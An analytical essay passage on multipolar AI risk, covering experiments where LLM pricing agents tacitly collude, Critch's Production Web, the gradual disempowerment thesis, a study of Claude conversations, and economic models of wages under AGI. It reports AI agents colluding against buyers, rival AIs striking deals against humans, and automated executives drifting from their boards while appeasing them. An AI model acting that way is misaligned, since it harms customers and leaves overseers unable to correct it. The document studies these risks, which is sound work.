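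Four GPT sellers usually let prices drift above even the cartel's level, so high that buyers left and everyone lost. The negative numbers for GPT therefore do not mean that its customers got low prices.

"Collusion" may not be the right word for what happened, because the sellers seem to have stopped changing their prices rather than conspired. Gemini always opened at a price of 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, while a perfect cartel would charge 2.05. Prices fell for about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped moving. After that, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, the Gemini seller lowered its own price in the next round only 22 percent of the time.

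Other experiments suggest more strategic behavior. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which agents often mentioned the danger of a price war, and charged more after researchers inserted that concern into their reasoning. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents with refined instructions kept prices high more steadily, and continued to do so in markets with different demand.

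Lee also describes an experiment in which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents. Pairs from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Forbidding collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

Greater differences between the algorithms seem to help more. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger language model with a smaller one, prices still rose by 21 percent, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. When they paired a language model with a much simpler learning program, prices rose by only 2 to 8 percent. The two kinds of system could not interpret each other's signals. In 2026 the leading companies all build large language models, so counting companies probably overstates how much diversity protects people.

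Keeping prices high is very different from taking power away from humans. Sellers can see each other's prices and try again every round, while a move against humans might be a single gamble with far more at stake. But the experiments show that AIs with opposed instructions can reach an outcome that benefits them at a third party's expense, even without exchanging messages.

### Rivals with opposed goals

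The AIs in the pricing experiments are rivals only because of their instructions. None of the experiments tests capable AIs whose training has given them conflicting goals, the situation Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree about most. Drexler's argument is strongest in this situation, because an AI that serves one government has a strong reason to expose a plot by an AI that serves its enemy. Yudkowsky replies that AIs with opposed goals can still gain by making a deal, and that superintelligent ones would be able to ensure the deal is kept.

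Whether rival AIs have reason to make a deal against humans depends on what they could take. Suppose that two AI-run blocs each control 30 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 40. If the blocs fight over what they already have, one's gain is the other's loss, so they have little to negotiate. If they split the human share equally, each ends up with half the world's resources. Humans could offer to side with one bloc against the other, but that bloc would be interested only if humans added to its strength or if it already cared about them.

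Even if the AIs check one another as Madison would have wished and never make a deal, they may still rule humans without any check. The branches of the US government restrained one another from 1789, but slavery lasted until 1865. The Constitution's checks mostly helped people who already had some standing in the system.

European colonial history is discouraging in much the same way. The European powers fought one another repeatedly and still divided much of the world between them. Their local allies often did badly when the fighting stopped. In 1783, Britain made peace with the United States and handed over a vast area west of the Appalachians. Much of it was home to Native nations that had fought on the British side, but the treaty didn't mention them. In 1900, eight powers sent a joint force to put down the Boxer Rebellion in China, and several of them were at war with one another within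 fifteen years.

Rivalry between empires sometimes protected a weaker state. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent between British Burma and French Indochina, partly because each empire preferred a buffer to a border with the other. Humans might survive between AI blocs for the same reason, but they would not have much control. Siam had to give up territory to both empires and had no say in what either did elsewhere.

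## How could humans lose control if no AI takes over?

Even if rival AIs never make a deal against humans and none of them tries to seize power, we can't conclude from there being many AIs that humans will stay in control unless we also assume that competition itself won't push them out.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents and no single defining event. Anyone who predicts such a loss has to explain how decisions that each look sensible could lead to a result nobody wants.

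### The Production Web

The best-known attempt to answer this is the "Production Web", a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021). Researchers publish an algorithm that can plan and use language, and competing tech companies turn it into "management assistant" software. The software studies a company's cash flows, workflows and messages, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can also run their staff directly and settle quarrels. It soon starts replacing managers in nearly every industry, and sometimes chief executives. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so almost all companies adopt it.

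The most automated companies are one another's best business partners because they answer faster and negotiate more inventively. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, and new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, begin to trade mostly with one another. Eventually this network, called the production web, can run without input from outside companies. One member builds an engineering version of the software that can improve the management version. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

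At this stage people have little to complain about, because the web sells them many goods very cheaply. But its companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and this leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or just appeasing them. A lawsuit would fail because antitrust law requires evidence that consumers are worse off, and they are doing very well.

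By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humans die out.

People in Critch's story lose control once nobody can shut down the production web, which happens well before they die and even if everyone is still rich. So Critch could be wrong that the web would deplete the oxygen and still be right that competition can end human control.

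Critch credits Scott Alexander with an earlier version of the idea. In 2016 Alexander coined the term "ascended economy" for a self-contained network of companies that operates without humans and gradually comes to disregard human values. Unlike the main danger in his essay on OpenAI, an ascended economy could arise without a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

### The same ending by different routes

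Critch tells the story three times with different details. In his second version, the software replaces engineers before managers. Companies then use it to build automated negotiators and eventually automated managers, with the same outcome. In his third version, the banks automate too and keep pace with the companies, so regulators still have records to examine. They demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how this benefits society. But some countries offer looser rules, attract the companies and boom. Stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. When alarmed citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that a shutdown would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

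Critch calls this pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is robust because it continues even if someone interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter which participant carries out which step. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

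In the Production Web, competition keeps the process going. A company that brought back its human managers would lose business to companies that hadn't, so correcting or shutting down one company's AI achieves little. Critch suggests giving every AI strong preferences against pushing humans aside, and also reducing the competitive pressure. He thinks both are arguably necessary.

Critch chose the same ending for all three versions, so they clarify his claim that it hardly matters who automates first but don't show that it is right. He also says that some robust processes are good for people. For example, he supports a proposal for market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI. It is hard to say in advance which processes would be stronger.

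### Would automated firms betray their shareholders?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments under Critch's post that the story leaves out its most important step. A firm with intent alignment, whose AI tries to do what the shareholders want, would also automate everything, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as possible. But efficient production doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. A steel company can make as much steel as its rivals and still pay the profits to its owners. Christiano asked where an aligned firm would use its resources against its shareholders' interests.

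Christiano also questioned the later steps of Critch's scenario. He argued that an aligned AI chief executive could explain to the board where things were heading, and that if food or oxygen ran short, an AI working for people would try as hard to secure them as other machines tried to secure electricity. He suspected that the disaster came from ordinary misalignment. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, which is a danger that can be explained without a theory of competition.

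Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that boards would choose to have less of it. In his version, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly, which keeps its decisions close to what the board wants. The board then notices that the meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach a deal, perhaps partly because of antitrust law.

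He also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That would be alarming if one bad decision among a million were enough to be fatal, but companies survive many bad decisions and can often correct them.

Christiano thought Critch's automated executive was plainly misaligned. He said that an AI that keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Their disagreement was partly about the word "misaligned". Both agreed that the AI drifts, but Christiano blamed the AI, while Critch blamed the boards' failure to bargain.

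But they also disagreed about how much it costs to keep humans in charge. Christiano thought it cost so little that competition would take ages to punish anyone for it. Suppose that everyone else reinvests 99 percent of their income, while one person reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this person's share of it would have fallen by about half. (If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of reinvestment, the fall is closer to a third, which helps his case.)

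But the result depends heavily on how much people spend. On the same assumption, somebody who reinvested only half of their income would end up with about 1 percent of their original share. They would also be about a hundred times richer than before, so they would lose influence but not comfort. Christiano's example is reassuring about people so wealthy that their needs take up very little of their wealth, but most people today are not that rich.

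Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run. He worried about the early years of the race, when he expected people who cared only about growth to get ahead. He imagined two countries that both want to preserve human values. In one of them, a business faction starts to put efficiency above everything else, too subtly for either country's leaders to step in. That country pulls ahead, and the other one copies it.

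Christiano asked why this faction would outgrow people who cared about human welfare but also invested for the future. Critch said that copying the faction would be the easiest way to gain influence. But this assumes the faction is already ahead, which is what Critch needed to explain. He also suggested that growth-minded groups in different countries would cooperate especially well because they share a simple goal. Christiano pointed out that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them.

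Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected on more practical grounds that a handful of governments could force a slowdown, and that they were few enough to bargain with one another. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion of a world economy of more than $130 trillion, and China produced over $14 trillion. Honest AI advisers would tell these governments' leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. Shulman thought this would make the leaders take the danger seriously, as nuclear weapons have. He conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with such advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't.

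In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance of a race to the bottom causing human extinction this century, and at most about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single AI. These are one man's guesses, but they show that someone can worry about AI mainly because there will be many AIs.

Christiano's view requires AIs that stay faithful when nobody checks on them and warn honestly about where competition is leading, and boards and governments that listen. Critch's scenario, the Production Web, requires AIs that are faithful enough for boards to keep using but not enough to be left alone, and boards that can't agree to slow down. The scenario would be hard to believe if either alignment or coordination went very well.

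Even if Christiano is right, he has mostly shown that automated firms needn't betray their owners, and most people have very little influence as shareholders. A firm could serve its shareholders perfectly and still dismiss its entire workforce and lobby against the taxes that would support those workers.

### Systems that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states give people roughly what they want for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

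Somebody who buys a cup of coffee relies on farmers, shippers and baristas, hardly any of whom care about the customer. The customer gets coffee because they have money, and most people have money because somebody pays them to work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and about 60 percent of national income has gone to labor for over a century. If AIs did most of the work, the money now paid to workers would go elsewhere, and the economy would start to produce other things.

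Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this change, much as Critch does. Companies that insist on close human oversight would struggle to compete with those that don't. Employers have to cover minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes for human workers, but very few such costs for AIs. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would make their own replacement more likely.

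Culture depends on people in a similar way. An ideology that killed all its believers would die with them, and societies with ruinous customs have tended to be outcompeted by others. This limits how harmful a successful idea can be. If AIs could write, spread and consume culture themselves, ideas could flourish even if no humans survived.

The evidence for this is thin so far. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behavior in other companies' models. But the harm has been small, as Kulveit and colleagues admit, and humans did most of the spreading.

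The state needs people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats its people too badly risks losing the army it recruits from them. AI could free a government from this dependence by supplying the revenue, administration and force, much as oil revenue frees some governments from having to tax their citizens.

The results might look pleasant. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative" from "absolute" disempowerment. People in relative disempowerment may have plenty of money, low crime and excellent public services, but little say over anything important. They still vote, but their politicians ask AIs which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) attributes the same outcome to institutions that treat human judgment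 as an expensive bottleneck. As people make fewer decisions, they become worse at making them, and so less able to object.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm.

Critch and Kulveit's group both blame competition for the loss of control, but in Critch's scenario companies end up with goals that conflict with human survival. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require such goals. Every AI might follow its instructions faithfully while people lost their wages, and with them their influence, because most of the instructions came from somebody else.

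The weakest part of the argument is the claim that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Competition doesn't eliminate everything inefficient. Elections and juries are slow and expensive, but countries have kept them for centuries without falling behind countries that lacked them. Human oversight of AI could survive in the same way if it were as small a burden as Christiano thinks. It would be harder to keep if a ministry with human officials took a month to make decisions that its foreign rival made in a second.

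### Why the state might not rescue the economy

A natural reply is that these systems keep one another in check. For example, if AI impoverished workers, voters could tell the government to tax the companies and share out the money.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this remedy moves the problem elsewhere. Redistribution would keep people fed, but they would depend for their income on a government that no longer depended on their taxes, and they would lose their leverage over it. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative AI content would need the power to decide what they could see and hear.

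Companies can also use their profits to shape laws and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. Companies that gain from replacing people with AI could do the same, then use the policies they won to grow richer. The incentives to hand work to AI are much the same in business, culture and government, so people could not count on one of them staying under human control while the others changed.

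This shows that the links between systems can spread harm, but not that they will spread more harm than they prevent. Tobacco is an awkward example because governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned most advertising, and smoking fell a great deal in rich countries. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the doctors, jurors and voters who brought this about had power because society still depended on people. If so, people would have to act against AI companies while that was still true, and they might not have the decades they needed to act against tobacco.

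### What conversations with an AI assistant can show

Researchers have made some measurements of disempowerment, but on a much smaller scale. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, using software that protects users' privacy. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

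They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. They also looked for users who left moral judgments to Claude, and for users who let it make personal decisions or take personal actions for them. Some of those users sent their romantic partners messages that Claude had written, word for word. The table shows how often conversations had severe potential for each problem, and how often they contained signs that it had occurred.

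| | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| **False beliefs** | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| **Moral judgments left to the AI** | 0.01% to 0.076% | none found |
| **Actions left to the AI** | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but if a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day behaved like Claude, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential for false beliefs. Rates were much higher in some areas. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development.

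Sharma and colleagues also graded over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The problems became more common over that year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers could not determine why. The cause may be a change in Claude, in the kind of people who leave ratings, or in what those people are willing to tell it.

The figures are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 percent of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that humans had not graded as severe. People who act on bad advice also often don't come back to say so, so the problems may be more common than the table shows. The study covers only Claude, and doesn't compare it with how often friends, horoscopes or search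 engines mislead people.

Even perfect figures would be little evidence of whether humans are losing control of society. Sharma and colleagues count people as disempowered if they have false beliefs, make judgments that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. By this standard, a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values is empowered. If a country handed its banks and ministries to AI and no chatbot misled anyone, the study would not detect the change. Two of the study's four authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the study says that humans could lose control of society with or without this kind of individual disempowerment.

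The study's results suggest a connection between AI assistance and loss of human control. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they have to compete with independent AIs. If those teams win, and their work reflects human values less well, then a growing share of the economy and culture will also reflect human values less well. That is plausible, but the study doesn't measure whether such teams win.

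Its most relevant finding is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for these problems. But they were much less pleased when they had acted on Claude's words and regretted it. So people may be happy to hand over decisions until they see the results, and in a whole economy the results might take years to appear.

### Would people let it happen?

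In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that in accounts like Kulveit's, every feedback loop makes things worse and society slides towards catastrophe without any real opposition. Past reactions to automation suggest that people would resist. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike, partly to win limits on the use of AI.

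Jedlička expects AI to produce two rival political blocs, one of people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and one of people who have lost their work or autonomy to it. He accepts that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. But the workers now at risk are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier victims of automation.

He is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They doubt it, because companies would use their growing wealth to sway politics and opinion, and governments could use AI to predict unrest and shut it down. But their point about policing only applies fairly late in the process. As long as soldiers and office workers are still human, people who object can strike, vote and hope that the army will refuse to move against them. Kulveit and colleagues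 say much less about why people would fail to use these powers while they still had them.

Jedlička's historical examples don't support his argument much. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. The Swing rioters had more success, as many farmers were slow to bring threshing machines back, but farm labor was so cheap that the machines had saved those farmers little. The Hollywood writers won limits on AI, but from studios that could not make their shows without writers. Resistance seems to work best when the machine's advantage is small or when the employer still needs the people who are resisting, and sufficiently capable AI would remove both conditions.

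Nuclear power and genetically modified crops are better examples for his case. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, and farmers in the European Union grow hardly any genetically modified crops. Public opposition can keep a useful technology out of rich countries for decades. But giving up these technologies didn't leave any country powerless against its rivals, as refusing to use advanced AI might.

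People also need a reason to resist. The Luddites were losing their livelihoods, while the workers in Critch's stories get generous retirement packages and very cheap goods. In a faster version of the Production Web, the automated organizations give homeowners free cars and yachts to keep them from supporting regulation. Jedlička himself says that redistribution could prevent the worst conflicts, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same redistribution would make people dependent on the state. A government that paid displaced workers well might therefore end the protests without restoring people's influence.

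So Jedlička gives a good reason to doubt that humans would lose control quietly, but less reason to think they would keep it. Revolts often fail, and the winners of a conflict over AI might not share control with everyone else.

Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global and permanent. Jedlička's best point against this is that Europe, China and the United States already regulate AI very differently, and he expects them to diverge further. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. A region that kept humans in charge could preserve such a means for its own people and, by example, for others. But in Critch's third version, the stricter countries give up their rules or stop mattering. How long a cautious region could hold out would depend on how much growth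 and military strength it had to give up, and Christiano and Critch never agreed on how much that would be.

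## What would workers earn if AI workers could be copied cheaply?

In the scenarios of Critch and of Kulveit and colleagues, AI replaces most human workers. But people whose jobs AI can do might keep working for lower pay. How low their pay would go depends largely on the cost of running one more copy of an AI.

Suppose an AI agent can do a bookkeeper's job as well and as quickly as a person can, and uses $0.50 worth of hardware and electricity an hour. At first there are few such agents, so businesses pay $20 an hour for one, as they would for a human bookkeeper. The agent's owner makes a profit of $19.50 an hour and can double it by running a second copy. Other owners do the same. Soon there is more bookkeeping on offer than anybody wants at $20, and the price falls to $15 and then to $5. Another copy is still profitable at $5, so the copying goes on until an agent earns about $0.50. That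 is a subsistence wage, because it just covers the cost of keeping the worker going. No business will pay a person much more than $0.50 for the same work, so the human bookkeeper earns $0.50 an hour too. (If the agent were twice as fast, she would earn $0.25.)

Chips might run short as companies rushed to make copies, which would raise the $0.50 cost for a while. The fall in price also depends on competition. A company with the only capable agent could hold the price at $15 by running fewer copies, but ten companies would undercut one another unless they colluded, as some of the AI sellers in Lee's pricing experiments more or less did. So competition between AI companies, which is supposed to protect people, makes people's wages fall faster.

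But the bookkeeper is also a customer, and if AI made everything else as cheap as bookkeeping, $0.50 might buy what $20 buys now. The important measure is therefore real wages, meaning what people can buy with their pay, and economists' models predict quite different outcomes for them.

### Hanson's contract lawyer

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) worked through the copying argument for "uploads", the emulated human brains he now calls ems. He imagines that somebody offers to pay for a copy of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. The copy would have to start without her job, possessions or spouse. She doesn't mind either way whether copies of her exist, so she agrees if she thinks the copy would earn enough to find its life worth living. If lawyers earn much more than that, she agrees even if the copy has to borrow the price of its hardware. She can make this decision as often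 as she likes, and she keeps agreeing until lawyers' wages fall to the least she would accept.

Most uploads might refuse, but a few willing lawyers are enough to bring wages down, provided that there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. Pay then falls to nearly the lowest amount that any one of them would take. There are more lawyers than before, but many of the original lawyers lose their jobs, and a large fraction of all lawyers are copies of one person.

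Hanson also expects the minimum that uploads will accept to fall. Uploads who value life even when it is hard or short make many more copies of themselves than those who insist on comfort, so most uploads soon share that attitude. Lenders speed this up by choosing candidates who will put up with almost anything, because those candidates are the most likely to repay.

The argument is simpler for AI agents, because their owner decides how many copies to run and doesn't have to persuade them. Hanson told Gizmodo that an em's pay would eventually cover the rent and running costs of its hardware, its share of the original training bill, and any bonus needed to persuade a second capable em to compete with the first. The training cost per copy can become tiny. If training an AI bookkeeper cost $1 million, and 10,000 copies each worked 2,000 hours, training would add $0.05 an hour.

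Economists call this kind of result "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Econlib (2009), an essay on Hanson's work, calls Malthus's model a colossal failure for biological humans but says it would apply once people could copy minds like software. It quotes Hanson's explanation for the failure, which is that economies have grown faster than anyone could produce well-trained people. A commenter on the essay *What about the horses* estimates that producing a new worker takes about 20 years for a human and 20 minutes for an AI.

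Machines have nevertheless raised wages for two centuries, and Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* offers an explanation of how they could later lower them. Hanson assumes that doing one job well makes the other jobs more valuable. While computers do only a few jobs, cheaper computers mostly raise the value of what people do. Eventually it becomes profitable to build machines that replace people directly. Investors then build them until a machine worker yields the same return as any other computer, and from that point wages fall along with computer prices. Hanson assumes that these prices halve every two years. A wage that halved as quickly would fall by 97 percent in a decade. With his numbers, the economy would meanwhile grow by 45 percent a year instead of 4.3 percent.

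He also cited a projection from his earlier work that the world economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025. It hasn't, although he said the projection was very uncertain.

### Bostrom's horses

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares human workers to horses. Carriages and plows made horses more productive and so more valuable, but cars and tractors later replaced them. In a passage reproduced on Afflictor, he says the United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. Owners sold many of the unwanted horses to meatpackers.

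According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the horses came to cost more to keep than their work was worth, even though feed had become cheaper. They were no worse at pulling plows than before, but tractors now determined what farmers would pay to have a field plowed, much as the AI agent determines what they would pay a bookkeeper.

Unlike horses, people can retrain, use new machines and own shares in the companies that replace them. But retraining only helps if there is some other job that AI can't do more cheaply. AGI, meaning AI that can do every kind of work people are paid to do, makes such jobs much harder to find. Owning shares does help, but it provides income from capital and doesn't raise wages.

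Bostrom also describes a population trap that doesn't depend on wages. *Superintelligence 17* explains that if every new mind received an allowance from a common fund, the population would grow until resources ran short, because the minds most inclined to reproduce would come to outnumber the rest. Requiring parents to pay for their own offspring would avoid this, but it wouldn't keep wages up, because the copies would still compete for work.

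The AI workers might matter more than the people they replaced, if they are conscious and vastly outnumber humans. *Superintelligence 18*, the guide to the next part of Bostrom's chapter, lists some of his worries about them. Employers would often find it convenient to copy a brain emulation for one task and then turn it off, which in a sense kills somebody. They might also select for minds that like being worked hard. In the long run, consciousness might disappear if workers without it earned more, and Earth could have an advanced civilization with nobody to enjoy it.

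In the discussion below the guide, a commenter whom others call Robin, presumably Hanson, replies that low pay is not slavery and that most people in history have been poor. The commenter adds that ems who worked long hours to survive would at least be free of hunger, cold and sickness, in surroundings we would find luxurious. Another commenter answers that competition would eliminate any luxury that distracted ems from their work. They could both be right if the luxuries cost little and did not distract ems from work.

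### Barnett's fixed supply of land

Barnett doubts that biological humans will remain dominant, and his prediction for their wages is hardly more cheerful. His 2025 argument, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard equation for an economy's output:

> Y = A L^a K^b W^c

Y is output, A is productivity, L is labor, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling labor, capital and land would double output. But the amount of land is fixed, and W can stand for any essential input that investment can't increase. AIs count as labor because they can do everything human workers do.

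In a competitive market, the wage equals the marginal product of labor, the extra output from one more unit of labor. In this equation, the marginal product is a × Y / L. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and that AI multiplies the supply of labor by 100.

| What changes | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the labor | 16 times as high | 16% of its old level |
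| 100 times the labor and capital | 63 times as high | 63% |
| 100 times the labor and capital, and 1.6 times the productivity | 100 times as high | 100% |

If labor grows 100-fold and nothing else does, output rises by a factor of 100^0.6, or about 16. Labor's share of that output is split among 100 times as many workers, so each earns about 16 percent as much as before. If capital also grows 100-fold, output rises by a factor of 100^0.9, or about 63, and the wage falls only to about 63 percent of its original level. The remaining loss comes entirely from the shortage of land.

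Hanson put the median world income in 2009 at roughly five times subsistence. A worker who started at that level would fall below subsistence if only labor grew, but would still earn about three times subsistence if capital kept up. Wages therefore depend heavily on whether people can build factories and power lines as fast as they can build AIs. Barnett suspects that they can't at first, because the world's computing power routinely doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a huge job.

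A 1.6-fold rise in productivity seems modest. It would take about 23 years at 2 percent growth a year, or five years at 10 percent. But the AI workforce might keep growing past 100 times. If labor and capital both grew a million-fold, the wage would fall to a quarter of its old level, and productivity would have to quadruple to restore it.

In this example, labor as a whole still receives 60 percent of output, but if the 100-fold workforce has 99 AIs for every human, human workers earn only 0.6 percent and the AIs' owners receive the other 59.4 percent. Owners of capital still get 30 percent and landowners 10 percent, in an economy 63 times as large if capital has grown in proportion to the workforce. People who owned a reasonable share of the AIs, capital and land would be far richer than before. Another Econlib post can therefore summarize Hanson as saying that wages will fall to subsistence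 for humans and robots alike, while humans continue to consume much more than that.

In earlier centuries, wages also had a floor at human subsistence, because a workforce that couldn't feed itself shrank until pay recovered. AI workers remove this floor, since they may need less energy than a person to do the same work. Barnett imagines that AIs might eventually become numerous enough to bid up the price of land, which is as useful for computer hardware as for growing food. A person might then be unable to earn enough to eat.

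He puts the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. He is fairly optimistic about the short run, when he expects AIs to speed up research and construction, perhaps enough to raise wages for many years. People may also be reluctant to trust AIs with some jobs, prefer to deal with other people, or pass laws that protect human workers.

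Barnett's pessimism about the long run depends on technology having limits. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a convincing argument that growth can't last 30,000 years, but he gives much less reason to think progress will run out by 2125. Progress might run out by then if AIs did thousands of years' worth of research in a few decades, but that research would also make workers more productive until progress ran out.

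### How much automation does it take?

Barnett's model begins with AIs that can do everything. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies how the economy reaches that point. Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks and assume that machines first master the ones that need the least computing power. All the tasks are necessary, so the economy can't make up for a shortage of one by doing much more of another.

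Suppose there are ten machines for every worker, and a machine is exactly as good as a person at any task it can do. When machines can do half of the tasks, there are plenty of machines for that half, but only people can do the rest, so labor is scarce and wages are high. As machines become able to do more tasks, the same number of machines is spread over more of them, while workers crowd into the tasks that are left. Once machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks, about 91 percent, each task has the same amount of labor or machinery. After that, some people have to go back to tasks that machines can do, and everyone's pay falls to what a machine earns. In general, workers stop earning more than machines once the share of tasks that machines can do reaches K / (K + L), where K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers.

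Wages peak before this point. In one example with ten times as much capital as labor, wages rise ever faster until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. As that share rises beyond about 83 percent, wages fall by roughly 85 percent.

More machines push the threshold back, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of it:

| How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
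|---|---|
| Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | They rise indefinitely |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some always remain | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

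The "collapse" is a fall of nearly two-thirds, from the wage of about 1.4 implied by Korinek and Suh's starting values to 0.5. Somebody who had been earning five times subsistence would still earn nearly twice subsistence. But when Korinek and Suh add a fixed input such as minerals, with 10 percent of income going to its owners, wages peak after about 10 years even in the first version, and labor stops being scarce after 25.

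In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, reaches a gentler conclusion. He finds that a worker's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to replace that worker. If replacing a nurse would use computing power that could otherwise produce $40 worth of goods an hour, the nurse can earn $40 an hour, however clever the AI is. People become replaceable, but their work still frees computing power for other uses.

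This resembles the bookkeeper's $0.50, where pay falls because hardware is cheap to make and its profitable uses soon run out. The large difference is that in Restrepo's model, extra computing power always adds the same amount to output, so both its value and wages stop falling.

Workers' share of income still shrinks toward zero, because human brains would supply so little of the total computing power. Together they might perform at most about 10^28 operations a second, and Restrepo cites an estimate that computers could eventually perform 10^54. But he argues that workers as a group would earn no less in total than before AGI. If they did, a representative group of them could move to a zone without AI and produce and earn what they did before. Some workers could still lose badly. Wages in each occupation change gradually if computing power is the bottleneck, but they can drop suddenly if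 computers are plentiful and software is the bottleneck.

Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if the zone needs something scarce that the AI economy also uses. He doubts that this would cost workers much, because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if land and energy are set aside, his guarantee may be weaker than it sounds, because labor is the only input in his pre-AGI economy, while today's workers depend on tractors, hospitals and power stations, most of which belong to somebody else. In Korinek and Suh's model, people earn 1.4 at the start because they have machines to work with. The wage then collapses to 0.5, which is exactly what they would earn without machines. After full automation, each machine costs more than three times as much to rent, because it can now do any task. People who set up a zone without AI would have to pay that price for their equipment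 or do without it.

So the two models are less opposed than they seem. Both imply a lower limit on wages, but that limit may be much lower than what people in rich countries earn now, and wages can fall below it if land or energy runs short.

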